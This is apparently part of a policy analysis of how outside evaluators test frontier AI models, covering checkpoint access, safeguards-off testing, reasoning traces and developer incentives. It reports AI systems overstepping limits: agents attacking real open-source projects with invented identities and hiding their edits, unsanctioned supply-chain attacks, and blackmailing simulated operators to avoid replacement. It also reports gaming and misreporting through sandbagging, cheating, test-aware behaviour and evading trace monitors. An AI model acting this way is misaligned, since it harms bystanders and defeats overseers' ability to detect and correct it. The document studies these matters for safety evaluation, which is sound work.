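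Evaluators can avoid some of the conflict by doing the slow work early. They can use a checkpoint to arrange access, build the software around the model and fix broken tasks, then spend the last few days rerunning the most important tests on the finished version. OpenAI arranged the manual testing of GPT-4o somewhat like this. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes successive phases on different checkpoints. In the fourth, 65 red-teamers worked with candidates for the final model, using the voice feature of the iPhone app as customers would.

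A developer can also release a model without giving an evaluator any time to test it, as Anthropic did with UK AISI when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic had not explained the decision, and the United States had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 in June, so the decision may have had little to do with what AISI might find. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month. By 25 September, however, there were reports that both companies might withhold new models from AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

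### What an early checkpoint signals

When evaluators find a problem in an earlier version, the developer can say it has since been fixed, and outsiders cannot check that without the final model. Honest and dishonest developers can both give this answer, so both can expect a damaging report to hurt them less.

In the signalling model from the previous section, sharing a checkpoint other than the released version can fail to distinguish a committed developer from an uncommitted one. Suppose evaluators have a 0.10 chance of finding something damaging at a committed developer and a 0.40 chance at an uncommitted one. Either developer loses 5 in staff time by sharing the checkpoint, and only 40 more if the report is bad, because it can disown the version tested. The expected loss is then 9 for the committed developer and 21 for the uncommitted one. If a reputation for commitment is worth 100,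 both will share the checkpoint.

Suppose instead that the evaluators get the finished model four weeks before release. The wait costs any developer another 30, and a bad report now costs 200. The totals become 35 + 20 = 55 for the committed developer and 35 + 80 = 115 for the uncommitted one, so only the committed developer agrees. The uncommitted developer refuses because it expects more damaging findings and could no longer blame them on an old version or claim that it heard of them too late to act. But if a rival were about to release a similar model, the wait could cost so much that the committed developer would refuse too. Outsiders should therefore not assume that a developer that allows only early testing has something to hide.

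OpenAI risked little with GPT-4 by this standard. It shared early versions, under a nondisclosure agreement, with a team whose findings it had no formal duty to consider. It deserves some credit for telling readers that the tests were inadequate and that the final model was better in ways that mattered, because it could easily have left both facts out.

The second test of Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave AISI a stronger version, and AISI published a more alarming result. But a company that sells AI for security work may welcome news that its model is unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic quoted the finding about both simulations in a progress report on its work with partners. A "bad" report on this kind of capability may do the developer almost no harm, or even help it. A developer risks more by letting evaluators look for deception or broken safety rules in the final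 model, since those findings have no advertising value.

Early testing leaves developers more time for repairs, which is a strong reason to do it and probably makes the released model safer. If evaluators find a flaw six weeks before release, the developer may be able to train it away. In the last few days, the developer can do little more than add a filter or postpone the launch. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, and Ticong reports that the researchers' findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences. Outsiders still need to test later versions to find out whether a repair worked and whether further training introduced another problem.

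### Tying a result to the released model

At a minimum, a developer or evaluator should identify the version tested and give its date, as METR's label partly does. It is more useful to state what changed afterwards, including further training and any changes to input length, tools, the system prompt and safeguards. OpenAI's remarks on GPT-4 included some of this, and readers could infer that ARC's result was more likely to understate the final model's abilities than to overstate them, though they could not tell by how much.

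Developers could roughly check whether evaluators' results from an earlier version apply to the released one without giving anyone new access. They have both versions, so they can run the same internal tests on each and publish both sets of scores. If the scores barely differ, the earlier results probably still apply, at least for the abilities those tests measure. Readers would have to trust the developer's figures unless the evaluator watched the tests or repeated some of them.

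A retest by the evaluator is better evidence. It need not repeat every task, but it should include those on which the checkpoint came closest to a dangerous result, with enough runs to detect a meaningful change. Ideally, the evaluator would test the final model both with and without its safeguards. In the earlier example of the hacking tasks, the result would be 15 with safeguards and 45 without them, and only the second result would show how much the model had improved. Evaluators placed inside a company could also sample checkpoints throughout a training run.

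AISI published its second Mythos Preview result after Anthropic had given partners the model, so the retest corrected the public record but came too late to inform that decision. A developer could agree in advance to an outside retest before release if its internal scores rise by a certain amount. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the version they tested after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the work and the developer cannot select its most flattering runs. Evaluators could then run the old and new versions side by side to see whether a different score comes from the model or from a change in the test.

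## Testing with safeguards removed: government institutes and rival developers

Evaluators who have the right version of a model can still underestimate it if its safeguards stay on. These safeguards include refusal training, filters (also called *classifiers*), and the suspension of accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Developers can lift each one separately for an evaluator.

| Arrangement | What the developer lifts | What remains | What a test measures |
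|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelisted account | Suspensions, and sometimes particular filters | Refusals and most or all classifiers | The product, or a version of it for vetted customers |
| Normal model, classifiers off | Classifiers | Refusals | What the model will do when nothing intercepts it |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | Refusals and classifiers | Little or nothing | Something close to the model's full ability |

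Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but it refuses 15 of those 60 and the classifiers block 35 of the other 45. A tester with a whitelisted account can attempt all 100 tasks and records a score of 10, whereas an ordinary customer might lose the account halfway through. With the classifiers off, the score is 45, and a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse, scores 60. Better classifiers could cut the first score to zero without changing the model, so a test with safeguards on measures the product and provides little evidence of the model's capability.

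Evaluators still need to test the whole product, because testing the model alone can't reveal some attacks. For example, in July 2025, CAISI, the American institute, looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two and at first thought them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and got past the product's protections about half the time.

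But the higher scores matter to anyone worried about jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), stolen weights, or the developer's own staff, who may run models without the public filters.

### The institutes' agreements

Governments have obtained most of this access through voluntary agreements. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute, AISI, added a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it added a collaboration with Microsoft that includes work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

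Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government testers configurations of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, including helpful-only models. Testers could build an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to each added defence. OpenAI also gave AISI helpful-only models for joint work on biological misuse.

Outsiders rarely see the contracts, which Brundage and colleagues describe as custom-made. They also say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outsiders therefore tend not to learn which safeguards an institute could switch off until it publishes a result or something goes wrong.

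### The runs of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated company networks. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do as a trusted partner. It also gave the agents (models working by themselves with software tools) access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

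In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI also had to work with GitHub, the site hosting the project, to remove what the agent had left and notify users, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

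AISI's counts imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of Sol's 35 (3 per cent). These rates are poor estimates of how either model usually behaves, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering its accounts and files to other agents, and later agents found and used them.

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. With that access and the classifiers off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI concedes much of this. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, and a faulty prompt made some of them think the task had no legitimate solution. But other agents misbehaved even though they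 had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Nothing stopped these agents because the classifiers were off, but that does not explain why they tried to misbehave.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to this and similar incidents by warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough". AISI now requires a positive reason for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

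Developers have had the same trouble in their own testing. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Testing without safeguards is therefore dangerous whoever runs it, and an outside evaluator adds another place where containment can fail.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

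AISI used a safer design when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. The classifiers were again off, but other language models simulated everything that Astra encountered, so it could not reach a real system. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the classifiers block the kind of activity AISI was looking for, and that AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. AISI was testing for misbehaviour, although evaluators more often remove safeguards to measure ability.

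AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against simulated projects outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

These figures compare models but do not measure how much the safeguards matter, which would require running Astra on the same scenarios with its classifiers on. The comparison with Sol is consistent with classifiers that stop nine attacks in ten, which would cut Astra's rate to about 3 per cent, and with classifiers that stop half, which would cut it to about 15 per cent.

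AISI did vary the instructions while keeping the model the same. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so clearer instructions helped a great deal but were not a reliable safeguard.

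There are reasons to be cautious about the 29.2 per cent. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated message told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as a yes, where a human supervisor might have said no. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra also drew fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in OpenAI's own simulation of everyday work: 34 in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse in a hacking exercise.

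AISI later tested capability under similar conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company's network with no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's results, published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in every completed run, with safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and AISI thought that better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve them.

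### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models that would have interrupted the other's tests. The models still had their refusal training, so neither company was testing a helpful-only version.

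OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed the system prompt well when a user tried to override it, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's two models declined less often and invented more facts.

Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mostly by having them interact with simulated users and employers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help with tasks such as developing a biological weapon or planning a terrorist attack. All the models, including Anthropic's own, at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being replaced. Anthropic judged that o3 behaved about as well as its own models, or better.

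Both companies withheld their unreleased models, so neither risked a finding that might delay a launch, and paying customers could have found many of the same faults. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August, before the results came out. A competitor has more reason than a government to publicise what it finds, so giving it access is riskier. But each company was about to publish on the other, which gave both a reason to be polite. Both still published unflattering results, and Anthropic praised o3 although doing so was not in its commercial interest.

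### What it costs, and whether a high score helps

To remove the classifiers for one evaluator, a developer has to run a separate endpoint, a server address that bypasses them. Anyone who steals the login gets a model with fewer protections, so the developer must also vet the evaluator's staff and monitor how they use the endpoint. A helpful-only model costs more because the developer has to produce and host another version. Government institutes have some advantage as evaluators because they can work with security agencies and use sensitive national-security knowledge in their tests.

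A developer that gives a competitor access must also worry that the competitor will use the model's answers to build a rival product. In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

In the earlier signalling model, these are shared costs. Suppose the endpoint and vetting cost 10, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a leak that would cost 1,500. The expected shared cost is then 10 + (0.01 × 1,500) = 25 for any developer, whether or not it is committed to safety. Harm to bystanders, as in AISI's July runs, counts towards this total only if someone holds the developer responsible for it.

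Whether the access separates the two types then depends on how much a developer stands to lose from what the tests reveal. For capability tests this may be little, since a high hacking score can also serve as advertising, as it could for Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported another result that could help sell a model. Success on the easy problems in a test that uses real off-the-shelf software and hardware rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra.

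A developer can also dismiss a result by saying that the tested version differs from the released one, as it can when evaluators test an early checkpoint. After the Zero Energy result, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. This was a fair point about the public product, but it did not address the finding about the model's capability.

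Another problem, which does not depend on advertising, is that a model's hacking ability is weak evidence of whether its developer keeps promises. If evaluators have a 0.5 chance of finding a dangerous capability at either type of developer, and the finding costs the developer 20, the expected cost of granting access is 25 + 10 = 35 for both types. If the finding costs 200, the expected cost is 125 for both. With a reputation worth 100, both types grant access in the first case and refuse in the second, so outsiders learn nothing about commitment in either case.

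Tests for misbehaviour are different if a careless developer's models misbehave more. Suppose a test has a 0.2 chance of finding something damaging for a committed developer and a 0.5 chance for an uncommitted one. If a damaging finding causes a loss of 200, the totals are 65 and 125, and only the committed developer agrees to the test. If both can halve the loss by pointing out that the safeguards were removed, the totals fall to 45 and 75, and both agree.

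A high capability score can also bring new obligations, because developers have promised to restrict models that cross certain thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the level at which its own rules require much stronger safeguards. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level, after the model broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. Astra then needed safeguards against malicious users and against its own unauthorised actions, during development as well as before release. These requirements make it unlikely that a developer would seek such a result only for its advertising value.

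Capability testing could still separate committed developers from uncommitted ones, even though a developer that obeys its own rules might seem to have the most to lose. This requires that the evaluator can publish and that the threshold is clear enough that the developer cannot argue its way around it. The Astra finding came from OpenAI's internal tests and expert assessments. A committed developer that has already found the problem will restrict the model whether or not outsiders test it, so their test costs it little more than the shared 25. An uncommitted developer might have ignored its internal result. If a published outside result has a 0.5 chance of forcing it to accept restrictions costing 200, access costs it 125 (25 + 0.5 × 200).

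Misbehaviour can also lead a developer to cancel a release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped the model's planned October launch because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done. Those tests were again internal. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra after AISI tested it, so there is no public case here of an outside test result alone stopping a launch.

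### Who has granted it

| Developer | Evaluator | Models | What the developer lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini (2025) | Some external safeguards |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Some external safeguards |
| Anthropic | American and British institutes | Several configurations (by 2025) | From nothing to all safeguards |
| Anthropic | AISI | Mythos 5 (July 2026) | Cyber classifiers |
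| OpenAI | AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Cyber classifiers or, for Zero Energy, safeguards generally |

Google DeepMind and Meta also work with AISI. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says the institute removes many of the public restrictions when it tests models, but does not say which ones each company has allowed it to remove. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not say in what configuration.

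Safeguards-off testing by a government therefore no longer distinguishes OpenAI from Anthropic. Refusing it may still reflect on a developer, but governments now influence that decision too. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI when, according to a news report Kelly cites, the White House asked both companies to hold back their next models until American authorities had tested them. A company that turned AISI away that September may therefore have been following its own government's request. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

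Evaluators need no such permission to test open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. AISI and CAISI jointly tested one of these models, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Evaluators can run such a model without the developer's filters and train it not to refuse requests, but anyone else who downloads it can do the same.

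## Seeing the model's reasoning: METR's tests from GPT-5 to the four-company report

Even without safeguards, a model may deliberately score below its ability. A model may also behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Final answers rarely reveal either behavior, but the raw reasoning trace sometimes does.

Developers usually hide raw traces from customers, partly because rivals could train on them. A model can learn more from imitating the reasoning steps in a trace than from the answer alone. Microsoft's red team, which tested GPT-5 before release, listed extracting traces among its "frontier harms", along with malware and help with weapons, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

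Raw traces are also unfiltered, so a model may work through a dangerous recipe in its trace before declining to share it. The developer could train the model to write more presentable traces, but the model might then learn to leave its bad intentions out of the trace and act on them anyway. If customers never see the traces, the developer has less reason to clean them up, so they stay more useful to the people who do read them.

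Evaluators want a model's reasoning traces because they help to show whether it was unable to do a task, refused, or deliberately underperformed. In results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, automated monitors that could read the model's traces were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs.

### GPT-5 and OpenAI's assurances

METR spent three weeks testing the reasoning version of GPT-5 before OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead them about its abilities, sabotage their work, or replicate itself outside human control. It thought these conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

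METR first measured GPT-5's ability, estimating its time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes. This was up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and in line with the trend. Evaluators can measure a time horizon without reasoning traces, but the result would be unreliable if the model had failed the longer tasks on purpose (*sandbagging*). OpenAI let METR read the traces in some of the assessments. METR ran an automated monitor over 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging.

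The sample was large enough that, if 1 per cent of the traces had contained a plan to underperform, a monitor that noticed only half of such plans would have had a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one. But the monitor could catch only plans the model wrote down, so METR also needed to know whether training had given the model a reason to leave them out. To find out, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The table summarises examples from the checklist and adds what would follow if each assurance were wrong.

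| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI asserted | If the assertion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not teach the model to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Clean traces are weak evidence of honest effort |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | Its abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its traces were harder to monitor | The model might fool a monitor that worked on earlier models |
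| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique that drastically improved performance | METR may have badly underestimated the model |

METR's conclusion about deception and sabotage depended most directly on the traces. The other two depended on them indirectly, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. All three also relied on what OpenAI told METR about the training, which METR could not inspect. METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that the traces exposed many cases of cheating.

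A developer can also give a wrong assurance in good faith. When METR later sought similar assurances for a review of an Anthropic risk report, its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make traces harder to monitor.

METR acknowledged that its tests lacked rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have faked the GPT-5 results, but it thought this would have required an unlikely jump in ability. It also said its access came too late to prevent some of the risks it was studying. A model can do harm inside the company, or thieves can steal its weights, before release.

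OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that the redactions covered the checklist's specific language, some longer trace extracts, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still had only a summary of the assurances those conclusions relied on.

### Models that suspect a test

When METR's staff read some of GPT-5's traces themselves, they saw the model reasoning about being tested and sometimes changing its approach to suit the kind of test. It correctly identified the METR task it was working on in one run, but named the wrong test or organisation in others.

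Apollo Research, which had rate-limited access to the traces, ran GPT-5 through more than 4,600 samples designed to elicit deception. The model took deceptive actions in about 4 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for o3. The traces showed deceptive reasoning before those actions, so the actions were probably not innocent mistakes. GPT-5 was less likely to mention being tested in the runs where it acted covertly, which suggests that it behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test. Apollo found it hard to tell whether the model was being honest for honesty's sake or to pass the test.

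This suspicion, called *evaluation awareness*, appears to be growing. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo, put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6 per cent for experimental models that Apollo studied with OpenAI. The experimental models had been trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model is rewarded for successful results. Because the two figures are for different companies' models, they do not show how much training changed any one model. But *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes an increase in evaluation awareness during a period of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities.

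An open model allows a cleaner comparison. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo that were identical except that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. That version mentioned roughly twice as often that it was being tested.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2 per cent when it does. If it suspects a test in a fifth of runs, evaluators will record a cheating rate of 8.4 per cent. If its successor suspects a test in four-fifths of runs, they will record 3.6 per cent, even though the successor is just as likely to cheat when it doesn't suspect a test.

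Evaluators with traces can score the two groups of runs separately. This is only a rough correction, because a model may be more suspicious of some tasks than others. Changing the awareness itself is more convincing, and Hobbhahn reports that removing it increased covert harmful behaviour while adding it reduced such behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

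All these rates include only the suspicions that models put into words. If a model's rate falls, the model may have become less suspicious, or it may have stopped voicing its suspicions.

### Four companies share their internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Tests tied to a public release can miss this danger, because staff may use a model for months before customers get it, if they ever do.

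Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with raw traces. Each company also shared non-public information about these models' abilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which came out on 19 May.

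Unlike some of METR's earlier evaluations, that report did not require company approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if shutting it down were a high priority. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

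Some of the evidence about the agents' motives came from their cheating. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to succeed or appear to succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a model that obtained the answer key and then made its own answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. Without the model's reasoning, that answer would look like an honest, imperfect attempt. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

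METR was open about the limits of the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without public notice. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR told readers only when it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with developers, and said this had affected which redactions it challenged. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not think central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

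METR did not have the same freedom to publish in all of its later work. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to raw traces, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

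### How far evaluators can trust a trace

A model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer, but the two are more closely linked on hard problems. In 2025, METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from that reasoning that it was using one. If a clue was simple enough to use without written reasoning, its use might leave no sign.

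This follows partly from how the models work. A standard language model does a fixed number of processing steps for each token, so to reason at greater length it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used information about the companies' model architectures to establish that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said that they had not intentionally trained traces to look legible. METR concluded that monitoring traces was likely to work for these models, although a trace could still mislead.

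That conclusion depended on the architectures of early 2026. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern over the reported use of *looped Transformers* in GPT-6 Astra. These models run the same layers several times before producing a token, so they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The experts mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable traces. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring such traces valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

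OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning traces better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded reasoning in ordinary text, and stressed that most of the evasion occurred when it had told the model to evade. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Astra can evade monitors than that it tends to.

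METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Yet METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out.

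Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in OpenAI's simulation of everyday work. It may be better behaved, better at keeping evidence out of its reasoning traces, or both, and clean traces cannot show which. AISI's finding that Astra attacked simulated software projects is less affected by this problem because it is based on the model's actions rather than its traces.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is hiding a dangerous tendency. Finding nothing in the reasoning traces lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if reading them would expose such a tendency nine times in ten, but only to about 7 per cent if it would do so three times in ten. An incriminating trace is strong evidence in either case, so evaluators should keep asking for traces. But they can no longer rely as heavily on finding nothing, which is one reason some now want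 access to models' internals.

### Four rivals send the same signal

When OpenAI showed METR GPT-5's reasoning traces in August 2025, the company may have stood out from developers that shared none. By March 2026, three of its main rivals had granted the same level of access in the same exercise, so an outsider could not use that access to distinguish the four companies. METR's understandable decision not to compare them removed another way to distinguish them.

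The exercise could still distinguish the four from other developers, but less reliably, because any of them could have withdrawn silently. In the earlier signalling example, granting trace access carried an expected loss of 30 for a committed developer and 70 for an uncommitted one, because either would lose 200 from a damaging report. If either could instead read its private report and leave, losing only 20, the expected losses would fall to 12 and 16, and both would join for almost any useful gain in reputation.

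The right to withdraw also changes what participation means, because a company could see METR's findings about it before committing itself. This makes the exercise more like the disclosure Milgrom analysed, where silence looks suspicious. But Milgrom's buyers know who the sellers are. If a fifth company had joined METR's exercise and left, the public would not have known, and so could not have drawn any conclusion from its silence.

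The companies took some risk by participating. They gave METR information that it could not have obtained through a public API, and they could not veto an embarrassing conclusion based on public evidence. Their participation is therefore some evidence of commitment to safety. It would be better evidence if METR had to announce withdrawals and could freely compare the companies.

### Developers missing from the exercise

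A developer may be missing from a METR report because METR did not ask it to take part, it refused, the two could not agree on terms, or it withdrew. Only some of these reasons reflect badly on the developer, and the public record seldom shows which applies.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that xAI has provided model access and tokens for METR's work, but xAI was not among the four participants. METR has also tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' involvement. Neither fact shows whether METR invited these developers to take part in the exercise. METR's website names Amazon as a past partner in piloting frontier risk assessments, but the public report covers only the other four companies. Amazon may have taken part in a different pilot.

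METR's silence also doesn't show whether a developer gave access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists confirming that METR lacks access to something among the slips staff should avoid, because this "reveals information by exclusion". That protects developers that have given access in secret, but it also means METR will not normally identify those that gave none.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer is committed to safety. METR invites 40 per cent of developers of either type. Of those invited, 90 per cent of the committed developers and 30 per cent of the uncommitted ones accept. If the outsider knows that the developer refused an invitation, the chance that it is committed falls to about 13 per cent. If the outsider knows only that it did not take part, the chance falls to 42 per cent, because METR never invited most developers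 of either type.

A company's absence from a later exercise could be more revealing, since 80,000 Hours reported in May that METR would repeat the work with any willing companies. METR lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the report METR published on 5 November covers only Anthropic. But that is not evidence that Google, Meta and OpenAI refused to take part. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said his company had started the process with METR earlier in the year.

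METR could make a developer's absence easier to interpret by publishing an open invitation before each exercise, with the proposed terms and a closing date. Developers could still decline for legitimate reasons, such as a security problem or a staff shortage, but they would have to explain why or accept that outsiders might suspect something worse.

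## Fine-tuning, internals and weights

An evaluator who can only prompt a model cannot change it, even with the safeguards off and the reasoning traces visible. Fine-tuning can make the model better at a dangerous task, so it shows roughly what someone who stole the weights, or a customer allowed to train the model, could get it to do. A fine-tuned score is only a lower limit on what the model could do after training, because a more skilled attacker might train it better, but it is usually a closer estimate than a score from prompting.

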